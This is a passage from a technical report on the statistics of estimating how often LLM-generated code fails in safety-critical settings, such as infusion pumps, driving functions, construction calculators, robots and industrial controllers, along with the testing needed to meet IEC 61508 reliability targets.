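An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true rate. Researchers can measure coverage by simulation because they choose the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at four sample sizes. With 100 results per set, the normal method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

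Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a harder test with twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98% and sample sizes of up to 100. The table also includes the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the observed results at random and records how much the rate varies. The last column uses random samples of real benchmark results.

| Method | Average coverage | With 15 results | Worst case | Real benchmark results |
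|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

Even with 100 results, the normal method's interval contained the true rate only 91.3% of the time. The method does worst when nearly all programs are correct. If the true rate is 98%, about 74% of samples of 15 contain no failures (0.98¹⁵), and each of these gives the interval "100% to 100%", which excludes the true rate. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling fifteen successes produces only successes.

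Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for ordinary use and describe Clopper–Pearson as wider than necessary. For code that could injure someone, the extra width seems worth having. The other three methods perform poorly at high success rates, and Clopper–Pearson was the only one of the four whose coverage never fell below 95%.

### Twenty programs with ten instructions each

All of these formulas assume that the results are independent. Verdicts on the same program usually aren't, since missed instructions tend to cluster.

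Suppose a team checks 20 programs with 10 instructions each, and the correlation between verdicts on the same program is 0.3. Each verdict contributes its own variance, which we can count as 1, so ten independent verdicts would have a total variance of 10. But ten verdicts also form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair adds 0.3. The total is 10 + 27 = 37, which is 3.7 times as large. The formula used earlier for judges with shared errors comes from the same reasoning. With *N* verdicts in total, *m* instructions per program and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent verdicts is:

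*N*ₑ = *N* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ ) = 200 / 3.7 ≈ 54

If 190 of the 200 instructions passed, a Wilson interval that ignored the clustering would run from 91.0% to 97.3%. Using 54 instead of 200 in the formula, to account for the clustering, would widen the interval to roughly 85.7% to 98.4%.

Adding instructions to the same 20 programs barely improves precision. With 20 instructions in each program, the effective number rises only from 54 to 60, and it can't exceed 67 (20/0.3) however many instructions are added. Doubling the number of programs instead raises it from 54 to 108.

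A team usually doesn't know the correlation in advance, but it can estimate the effect from the results. The *clustered standard error* takes every pair of verdicts on the same program, multiplies their distances from the overall average, and adds these products to the ordinary variance:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)(*y*ⱼ − *ȳ*) )

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *ȳ* is the overall pass rate. If failures tend to occur together, most of the products are positive and the interval widens. This method works well with many programs, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage was still too low with few. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

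A cluster can be larger than one program. For example, Harness-IF's 37,616 verdicts all came from 60 tasks, so any confidence interval computed from them has to treat the task as the unit.

### Running each task more than once

A team might run each of its 100 tasks ten times and report 1,000 results. Whether this makes the rate more precise depends on where the variation comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, from different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, from the choice of questions. With *N* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average is:

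(1/*N*) × ( variance between tasks + variance within tasks / *K* )

Repeated runs shrink only the second term, the variation between runs of the same task. Suppose a model's average success rate on 100 tasks is 80%. If it has an 80% chance of solving each task, all the variation is between runs, and running each task ten times cuts the standard error from 4 percentage points to 1.3. If it always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20, the standard error stays at 4 points however many times the team runs each task. With only one run of each task, the team can't tell which case it has.

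Real models fall in between. NIST found that a group of language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, answering questions about small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. When asked the same question again, the models were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their success varied more from question to question.

Some teams run a benchmark several times and report only how much the overall score varied between runs. That variation is a fair margin of error for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed, but it is too narrow for generalized accuracy because it leaves out data noise. In NIST's comparison of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions it represents.

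Repeated runs are much more valuable for comparing two models on the same tasks. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so that part of the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang gives these figures for HumanEval, with 164 tasks and models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Smallest difference that would count as significant |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
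| Separate scores, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Task by task, one run | 8 points |
| Task by task, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

A team choosing between two models should give both the same tasks and run each task several times. If the team instead wants to estimate one model's accuracy rate on future work, adding tasks is a better use of its money than repeating runs.

### Small changes to a task

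A model that writes a correct routine for one request may fail on an almost identical one. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson tested this in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, using 60 templates with details that could be changed. One was a request for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, with the positions varied. They ran fixed tests on each answer and compared it with a reference solution on random inputs.

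The 22 models produced 1.32 million answers. They solved some templates for every choice of details and others for none, but they solved a substantial share for only some choices. Setting the temperature to zero made some models more consistent but had little effect on their accuracy. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

Correct pump code for a five-second alarm deadline is therefore good but incomplete evidence that the model would write correct code for an eight-second one. A team that expects to need many versions should sample several deadlines, drug concentrations and limits. It should count each family of related requests as one cluster, because a hundred variations on the same routine provide less information than a hundred different routines.

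### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

So far the verdicts have all been right. Suppose instead that 80% of a model's programs are correct, and that a judge accepts 95% of correct programs and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts:

0.95 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 76% + 6% = 82%

The measured rate looks almost right because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. But 6 of every 82 accepted programs are wrong, or 7.3%. And the cancellation depends on the true rate:

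| True accuracy | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 91.8% |

This judge overestimates the accuracy of weak models and underestimates that of strong ones. A real improvement of 45 points, from 50% to 95%, would be measured as 29 points.

The correction runs the calculation backwards. Let θ be the true accuracy, *q*₁ the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, *q*₀ the share of wrong programs that it rejects, and *p* the rate it reports. Then:

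*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀), and therefore:

θ = ( *p* + *q*₀ − 1 ) / ( *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 ) = (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.65 = 80%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It corrects the overall rate but can't identify which accepted programs are wrong.

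The divisor, 0.65 here, measures how well the judge separates correct code from wrong code. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. Dolcetti and colleagues' Gemma 7B accepted almost everything, so its divisor would be close to zero. It would report nearly the same rate for good and bad code, and no formula could recover the true rate. A low defect count from a weak judge is also poor evidence that the code has few defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives the example of a judge that finds only about 20% of defects. If it never raises a false alarm and reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate is about 50%. If it reports none, the true rate could be almost anything.

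A team has to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from programs that a trustworthy person has also checked, and that estimate has its own margin of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the three sources of uncertainty. For *n* programs that only the judge has checked, plus *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong ones that a person has checked too, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

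( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ) / ( *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 )²

In one example, 1,000 programs have only the judge's verdict, and another 200 have both that verdict and a known status, with 160 correct and 40 wrong. The corrected rate is 80%, give or take 7.1 points. Treating the judge's 82% as the true rate would give a margin of only 2.4 points. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's mistakes happened to cancel. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

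The 200 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so using the judge made this estimate less precise. If a judge is equally good at recognising correct and wrong code, it has to be right about 89% of the time for this correction to beat human checking alone when the true accuracy is 80%, and about 96% of the time when the true accuracy is 95%. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

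Clustering and checker errors can occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of scientific peer review, handled both with a bootstrap. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and measured its error rates on 164 pairs. Each of the bootstrap's 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, redrew the judge's error rates to reflect their uncertainty, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For code, a team would draw whole programs or tasks, and it should have many of them because the bootstrap performs badly with small samples.

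### Using a small sample of human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same human verdicts. The judge checks every program, a person checks a random sample, and the team uses the sample to measure how far off the judge's rate is. In the example, the judge would typically accept 164 of the 200 sampled programs (82%), and the person would find 160 correct (80%). The judge's rate is therefore 2 points too high, and subtracting 2 points from its rate on the other 1,000 programs gives 80%.

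A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

θ = human rate on the sample + λ × ( judge's rate on the other programs − judge's rate on the sample )

If λ is 0, the judge's verdicts have no influence, and if λ is 1, the formula is the simple subtraction above. The method estimates the value of λ that gives the narrowest interval, which is about 0.6 here. These are the margins for the same judge and the same 200 human verdicts:

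| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ± 5.5 points |
| Correction from the judge's two error rates | ± 7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the best λ | ± 4.4 points |

The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the person's. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human verdicts that would be equally informative on their own:

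*N*ₑ = *N*ₗ / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − *N*ₗ/*N*) )

*N*ₗ is the number of human verdicts and *N* is the total number of programs. For this judge ρ² is 0.46, so using it with 200 human verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 320 human verdicts alone would. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human verdicts, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The person must check a random sample, not the programs that look interesting. Anyone who adjusts the judge's prompt should use programs outside that sample, or the judge will look better on the sample than it is.

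The correction is still needed when a judge agrees well with people. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their averaged grades agreed substantially with those of trained human raters. The models' raw grades showed highly significant differences between topics (chance alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 tries), but neither the human grades nor the corrected ones showed a significant difference. Perfect agreement on a small sample can also mislead, because by the rule of three, a judge that matches a person on all 30 programs in a sample could still be wrong on nearly 10% of the rest.

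Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives biased results if the human-checked sample has a different accuracy rate from the programs under study, for example because it came from an older model. The older correction, based on *q*₁ and *q*₀, still works in that case, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as before. Those rates may change, since a better model may make subtler mistakes that the judge misses more often. For a single batch of programs, a fresh random sample with prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

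### Checking the rate again and again

A team that uses a model every day will want to watch its accuracy as results come in, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single check. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one misses it grows with every check. If the team stops testing as soon as the measured accuracy looks good, it is likely to stop on a lucky run.

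*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured how checking results repeatedly affects error rates, using six simulated models of equal ability and 2,000 questions. Ordinary methods wrongly ranked the models in 3.3% to 3.6% of runs with one planned check, and at some point in 30% to 51% of runs with 200 checks. A method designed for repeated checks was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

Such methods produce a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once in at least 95% of repetitions. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval is therefore valid whenever the team decides to stop. One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a particular accuracy rate. Suppose the team wants to show that a model is more than 90% accurate. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, multiplies it by 1.1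 after every correct program and divides it by 10 after every wrong one. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the bet is fair:

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

If the true rate is below 90%, the gambler loses money on average. A gambler who can't expect a profit has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 times the starting money. The team can therefore check the gambler's total after every program, and if it reaches that level, the team can rule out a true rate of 90% or lower with 95% confidence.

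An unbroken run of 32 correct programs is enough (1.1³² is about 21). A test planned in advance for a fixed number of programs would need 29, so being able to check the results at any time requires three more programs here. One wrong program cancels the gains from about 24 correct ones. If the test is repeated for every possible rate, with bets in both directions, the rates that no gambler has beaten form an interval. *CELEUS* (2026) uses bets of this kind to evaluate language models and chooses which outputs to check so that the interval narrows faster.

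*Control charts*, which factories have long used, help a team tell whether the rate has changed. The team checks a batch at regular intervals, plots the result and investigates when it falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors from the normal level. With 100 programs a month and a normal rate of 95%, the lower limit is 88.5%, so a month with 88 or fewer correct programs raises the alarm. Chance alone would do that in about 0.4% of months, or once in nearly 20 years. The chart is slow to detect smaller changes. If accuracy fell to 90%, each month would have only a 30% chance of raising the alarm, and the team would wait more than three months for one on average. Charts that add up small shortfalls from month to month detect such a drop sooner.

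### After a model update

With either method, old results do not measure a new model's accuracy. A confidence sequence usually assumes that the true rate is the same for all the results. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons why this assumption fails in practice. Requests change over time, users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the system, and developers update the models.

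When the model, prompt, temperature or kind of device changes, the team needs a fresh sample of programs and should calculate a new interval from that sample alone, because each of these changes can affect the accuracy rate. The tasks can stay the same if they still represent the work. Keeping them lets the team compare the old and new models task by task, which needs far fewer results than comparing two separate scores. If the judge is a language model and its developer updates it, a person also has to check a new sample of its verdicts.

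A routine already installed in a pump keeps the same code when the model that wrote it is replaced, so its probability of failure on demand changes only if the device, its settings or the demands on it change.

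## What have trials in safety-critical fields found?

Besides the truck and steel-mill trials described earlier, researchers have tested generated code for construction safety, driving, household robots and factory equipment. They reported failure rates from zero to 100%, depending on how hard the task was, how old the model was and what the check examined.

### Safety calculators for building sites

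In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) tested what happens when people on a building site ask a chatbot for a safety tool and use it without reading the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests about scaffolds, trenches, cranes and similar hazards. Fifty imitated a safety manager who cites regulations, fifty a foreman in a hurry, and fifty a worker who leaves out important facts. Three small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each answered every request with a Python script.

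Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85.3%) ran without crashing. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether the formulas, thresholds and output of those 384 matched US workplace safety regulations. It judged 210 correct and 174 incorrect, a silent failure rate of 45.3%.

One foreman asked for a tool to tell whether scaffold planks would hold two men. The script used invented figures of 180 pounds for each man and 500 pounds for the planks' strength. It compared 360 with 500 and reported that the planks were safe. The regulation requires a scaffold to hold four times the intended load, which here is 1,440 pounds.

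Another script gave the right answer by luck. It was meant to show whether a guardrail would hold someone leaning on it, and it compared the strength of an invented rail, 500 newtons, with the weight of an invented worker, 687 newtons. It correctly reported that the rail was too weak. But the regulation requires a rail to withstand 890 newtons regardless of who leans on it, and the script would have approved the 500-newton rail for anyone lighter than about 51 kg. The judge rejected the script because it also examined the formula, whereas a test of the output alone would have passed it.

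GPT-4o mini's scripts were the least likely to crash (94.7% ran) but not the safest, because they had the highest silent failure rate (56.3%). Only 3.3% of them had error handling, compared with 16% across all three models. Error handling is code that deals with bad input, such as a word where a number belongs. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scripts crashed about a third of the time, but those that ran had the lowest silent failure rate (35.3%).

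Scripts relied on invented safety values in 64.7% of cases for the safety manager's requests, 82.0% for the foreman's and 87.3% for the worker's. These rates don't show how often models invent values unprompted, because Uddin told the models to fill any gap with a realistic value and not to write scripts that ask the user for input. The instructions were the same for every request, so the differences between the three groups come from the requests. But informally worded requests also tended to leave out facts, so we can't tell from the study whether the wording or the missing facts mattered more.

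Uddin gives a 95% confidence interval of 40.3% to 50.4% for the silent failure rate, but this doesn't allow for the judge's mistakes, which could have made the estimate too high or too low. The judge had no copy of the regulations and relied on what it had learned in training. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts, and their grades closely matched the judge's, but neither was a safety specialist, so all three could have been wrong about the same regulation.

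### Driving functions in a simulator

Researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden wanted to filter out bad code before engineers spend time reviewing it. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), they asked GPT-4 Turbo and five open models to write four driving functions, 20 times each. They ran the code in a traffic simulator and counted a program as successful only if it passed every test for its function.

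| Function | GPT-4 Turbo, successes out of 20 | Best open model, successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Move right if another car is in the lane | 18 | No more than 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 |
| Change lanes to avoid a collision | 1 | 0 |

The last function takes over when braking can't prevent a crash. In five of its seven test scenarios, another car cuts in and brakes only 0.4 seconds ahead, less than the 0.75 seconds even a skilled driver needs to react. In two of those five, a third vehicle also blocks the lane the car would normally escape into. The other two scenarios contain no danger, and the car should stay in its lane.

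Some programs changed lanes too late because they used the wrong safety threshold. In the second function, some requested the same lane change twice and drove the car off the road. Most models wrote code that divided by the difference in speed between two cars, which makes the program crash when the speeds are equal. A reviewer can look for each of these faults.

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, added a repair step. A script turned the simulator's log into plain sentences, such as when the car had crashed and at what speed, and the model had one chance to correct its code. With GPT-4, this raised the number of fully successful programs from 6 to 11 for cruise control and from 1 to 2 for collision avoidance. Some repairs made the code worse, and six of the 20 corrected collision-avoidance programs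 crashed in at least one scenario. The software kept whichever version passed the most tests, so a bad repair only wasted time.

The two papers give the same first-attempt counts for these functions, apparently from the same runs, so the second doesn't confirm the first. One success in 20 is also imprecise, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.1% to 25%. The repaired programs passed the same scenarios that had supplied the feedback, so they might fail in new ones.

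The simulator is still a sensible filter. One attempt with its repair took less than three minutes, so 20 took under an hour. An engineer would then need to read only the best candidates. Passing the filter doesn't show that those candidates are safe, because choosing the best of many programs favours any that happen to suit the seven scenarios. The researchers also suggest mixing some failed programs in with the good ones, to check that reviewers still notice faults.

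*Generating Automotive Code* reports a smaller trial of adaptive cruise control. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the function in C++ and revised it until it passed four kinds of check, ending with unit tests. Across three runs, this took 16.3 rounds on average. The model was not given the details of failed unit tests, which made it harder for the model to fit the code to the tests. In a driving simulator, all three versions stayed roughly 10 metres behind a car whose behaviour varied at random.

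The braking limit in this study shows how a car can meet a requirement and still be unsafe. The specification capped acceleration and braking at 5 m/s², except in an emergency, yet the study reports as a success that braking stayed below the cap even in emergencies. If both cars are travelling at 72 km/h and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. A car limited to 5 m/s² needs 40 metres, so with a 10-metre gap it would hit the car in front.

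### Following coding rules without doing the task

MISRA C and MISRA C++ are coding rules for critical systems, originally written for the car industry. They restrict constructions that are ambiguous or easy to get wrong, and tools can check for many violations without running the program. Engineers need a written justification to break a "required" rule, while "advisory" rules are recommendations.

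In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for a fully MISRA-compliant C++ program that calculates checksums, which reveal whether data has changed in transit. The five programs contained between 13 and 67 violations. The one with the fewest, from DeepSeek, didn't compile. Of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program, 12 came from a single line of test data, so the count is a poor measure of how many separate problems the program had.

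Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, also ran the code. Six AI assistants each wrote two C programs three times, for a total of 36 files. They did well on a checksum, averaging between 0.3 and 2.3 violations per file. The harder task was an encoder that removes every zero byte from a message, so that a zero can mark where the message ends:

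| Assistant | Average violations per file | Files that worked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 3 (one after a correction) |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.4 | 2 |

Claude's files followed the rules best, but two of the three added zeros to the message. Each assistant produced only three files, so the ranking could easily change if the trial were repeated. Öztop also gives two different versions for Gemini and none for either Copilot, so those results can't be tied to particular models.

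Compliance differs from correctness because MISRA governs how code is written, whatever the code is for. The encoders most often violated an advisory rule that a function should have only one exit. The `safe_rate` function from the earlier section on proof has two `return` statements, so it breaks that rule, although it provably enforces the hard limit. A C version of the routine with the late alarm could follow every MISRA rule and still raise the alarm late, because none of the rules concerns blockages.

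Checking code against the rules is still worthwhile, because it can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Three of the violations in Öztop's study involved calculations that could point to an invalid place in memory. They were in decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added without being asked.

### A robot in a changing room

A correct program written by a model for a robot can soon become wrong if the robot's surroundings change. For example, if a command sends the robot to a particular spot and somebody then puts a chair there, the command could cause a collision.

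*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeBot, a system that checks a program both before and during its run. The model writes in a small language made for the robot, and VeBot first checks the program for errors such as a missing number. It then checks the program one section at a time against the robot's latest map, and runs each section before checking the next. If a destination lies outside the mapped area, the robot goes to the nearest point known to be reachable, updates its map and checks again. If the route is blocked, the model has to rewrite that section.

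VeBot succeeded on 12 to 14 of 15 tasks with a real robot (80% to 93%), depending on which of five models wrote the program. Unchecked Python code succeeded on 20% to 40% of the tasks, but it had only one attempt, while VeBot allowed up to five rounds of repair. Two other methods that also allowed five rounds succeeded on 33% to 53%, so most of VeBot's advantage remains in a fairer comparison.

"Success" here means that the program ran without an error, a collision or a planning failure. For the request "I am thirsty", a robot that fetched an empty cup without bumping into anything would therefore have succeeded. VeBot also can't rule out a collision if something moves after it has checked a section of the program. Nie and colleagues leave such unexpected changes to future work.

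### Industrial controllers

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models on more tasks. Both concern programmable logic controllers, the computers that run conveyors, lifts and other factory equipment. A controller repeats a short cycle called a scan, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared generated programs with hidden reference programs after every scan. They tested eight models on 301 tasks, using four ways of generating code, for a total of 9,632 results. The program compiled in 84.0% of these but matched the reference throughout in only 72.1%. When a model wrote the program directly, the success rate fell from 87% for tasks whose reference had at most 20 lines to 49% for those with more than 80.

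Checking every scan caught many faulty programs that less frequent checks missed. Of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. One program had to shift four stored bits by one place, so that 1111 became 0111 when a 0 came in. The generated code overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new 0 spread to all four places. A reset two scans later hid the mistake. If those bits had controlled motors, three motors that should have been running would have been off for two scans.

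The reference programs were adapted from existing code and reviewed by two engineers, but any mistake the engineers missed would count as correct behaviour. Half of the tasks had tests of 15 scans or fewer, which may be too short to reveal a rare fault.

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected each generated program to a simulated plant, so that its commands moved equipment and the sensors responded. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip.

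Kim and colleagues wrote 100 tasks and ran each program under several conditions, such as different response times, for a total of 473 cases. Six models wrote three programs per task. The table shows GPT-5.5's results for tasks that position equipment and tasks that move workpieces. "Unsafe" is the share of executed cases in which the program broke a safety rule, for example by making a prohibited movement.

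| What the program has to coordinate | Positioning: completed | Positioning: unsafe | Workpieces: completed | Workpieces: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One basic function | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Several steps of one job | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Separate jobs sharing equipment | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

The models had a single attempt and couldn't run their code. An agent that could test and revise its work might do better, although four systems that add automatic checks and repairs to GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. In one of these systems, a model wrote both the program and the properties for checking it. Both required the receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the plant, the device couldn't confirm this until the gripper had let go, so the program passed its checks but could never finish the job.

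Kim and colleagues also tested their own checker. It accepted a correct reference program in all 473 cases and caught all 542 programs they had deliberately made faulty. This is good evidence that the checker applies its rules properly, but the simulated plant leaves out contact forces and bending, so the checker can't detect whether a gripper would crush or drop a real part.

### Sample sizes and newer models

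The number of programs in a trial can give a misleading impression of how much ground it covers:

| Trial | Programs or attempts | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 9,632 | 301 |
| Kim and colleagues, direct generation | 1,800 | 100 |
| Nouri and colleagues, first attempts | 480 | 4 |
| Uddin | 450 | 150 |
| Nie and colleagues, VeBot only | 250 | 50 |
| Öztop | 36 | 2 |
| Umer | 5 | 1 |
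| *Generating Automotive Code* | 3 | 1 |

The Volvo and Chalmers trial produced slightly more programs than Uddin's, but its programs cover only four functions. It gives a fair idea of how the models it tested handled those functions, but little evidence about driving software in general. Even large sets of tasks can be narrow. More than half of Chen and colleagues' tasks came from three code collections, and GPT-5.5's results on the hardest controller tasks come from 30 tasks.

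Most of the failure rates probably overstate how often current models fail. *PLCWorld* tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. On the easiest tasks, GPT-4o completed about 9% of cases and GPT-5.5 completed 84%. On the hardest, the figures were 0% and 25%. The construction and driving trials used models of roughly GPT-4o's generation or older, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5. Nobody can calculate today's rates from these results, because the improvement varied so much with the difficulty of the task.

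The weaknesses of the checks are less likely to go out of date. A check of only the final scan will miss a brief fault, and a MISRA tool will accept code that sounds an alarm too late, whichever model wrote the program. None of these trials tested code for aircraft, trains or medical devices, so a team that wants a failure rate for pump software would have to measure it on pump tasks with the model it intends to use.

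## How much evidence does safety-critical use require?

A team that measures a failure rate for its pump software also needs to know what rate would be low enough. Safety standards set stricter targets for software whose failure could do more harm. Testing can show that a program meets the looser targets, but showing that it meets the strictest ones would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### Targets for failure

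IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, used mainly in industry. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each level allows a tenth as many failures as the one below it. The standard limits the probability of failure on demand for a system that seldom has to act, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. It limits dangerous failures per hour for a system that works all the time. Medical devices and cars have their own standards, but the arithmetic below applies to them too.

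The best-known target is civil aviation's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this isn't excessive. If one critical system failed at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The total risk would be higher because an airliner has many critical systems.

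### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a team wants to show that a program fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of *n* independent demands all succeeding would be 0.999ⁿ. For 99% confidence, that chance has to fall to 1%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.01, so *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603

This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, with a stricter confidence level. For the pump's blockage alarm, a tester could simulate 4,603 blockages of thirty seconds each in about 38 hours. If one alarm were late and the team did not change the program, the team would need about 6,640 blockages in total to support the same claim. If the team fixed the fault, it would have to restart the count from zero because the fixed program would be a new program.

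For a program that runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*). With a rate of one in a billion and 95% confidence, the calculation is:

*t* = −ln 0.05 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours ≈ 340,000 years

An annex to IEC 61508 lists the failure-free history needed for each level, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce. These are its figures for demands at 99% confidence and hours at 95%:

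| Level | Failures per demand | Demands without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The annex is guidance, not a requirement. Its figures are conservative because they use the strict end of each SIL's range. For example, the 4,600 demands for SIL 2 would show a failure rate below one in a thousand, although SIL 2 requires only a rate below one in a hundred.

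### What the calculation assumes

The test inputs have to resemble those the program will receive in use. If every simulated blockage is a sudden kink in the tube, 4,603 successes are little evidence that the program will handle a clot that closes the line over several minutes. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which flew differently from Ariane 4 and failed.

The demands must also be independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Programs that store data can break this assumption. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong output, so the program would succeed 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A tester who restarts the simulated pump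 before every blockage would miss any fault that appears only after weeks of use.

The oracle has to detect failures. The thirty-second blockage test would pass the faulty pump routine all 4,603 times because it does not check when the alarm started. More tests would make the team more confident in a false result.

Finally, the program and the hardware it runs on have to stay the same. This matters especially for generated code, because repeating a request can produce a different program, and the original program's test results don't apply to the new one.

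### Why testing can't support the strictest claims

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). It would fail about once in ten billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

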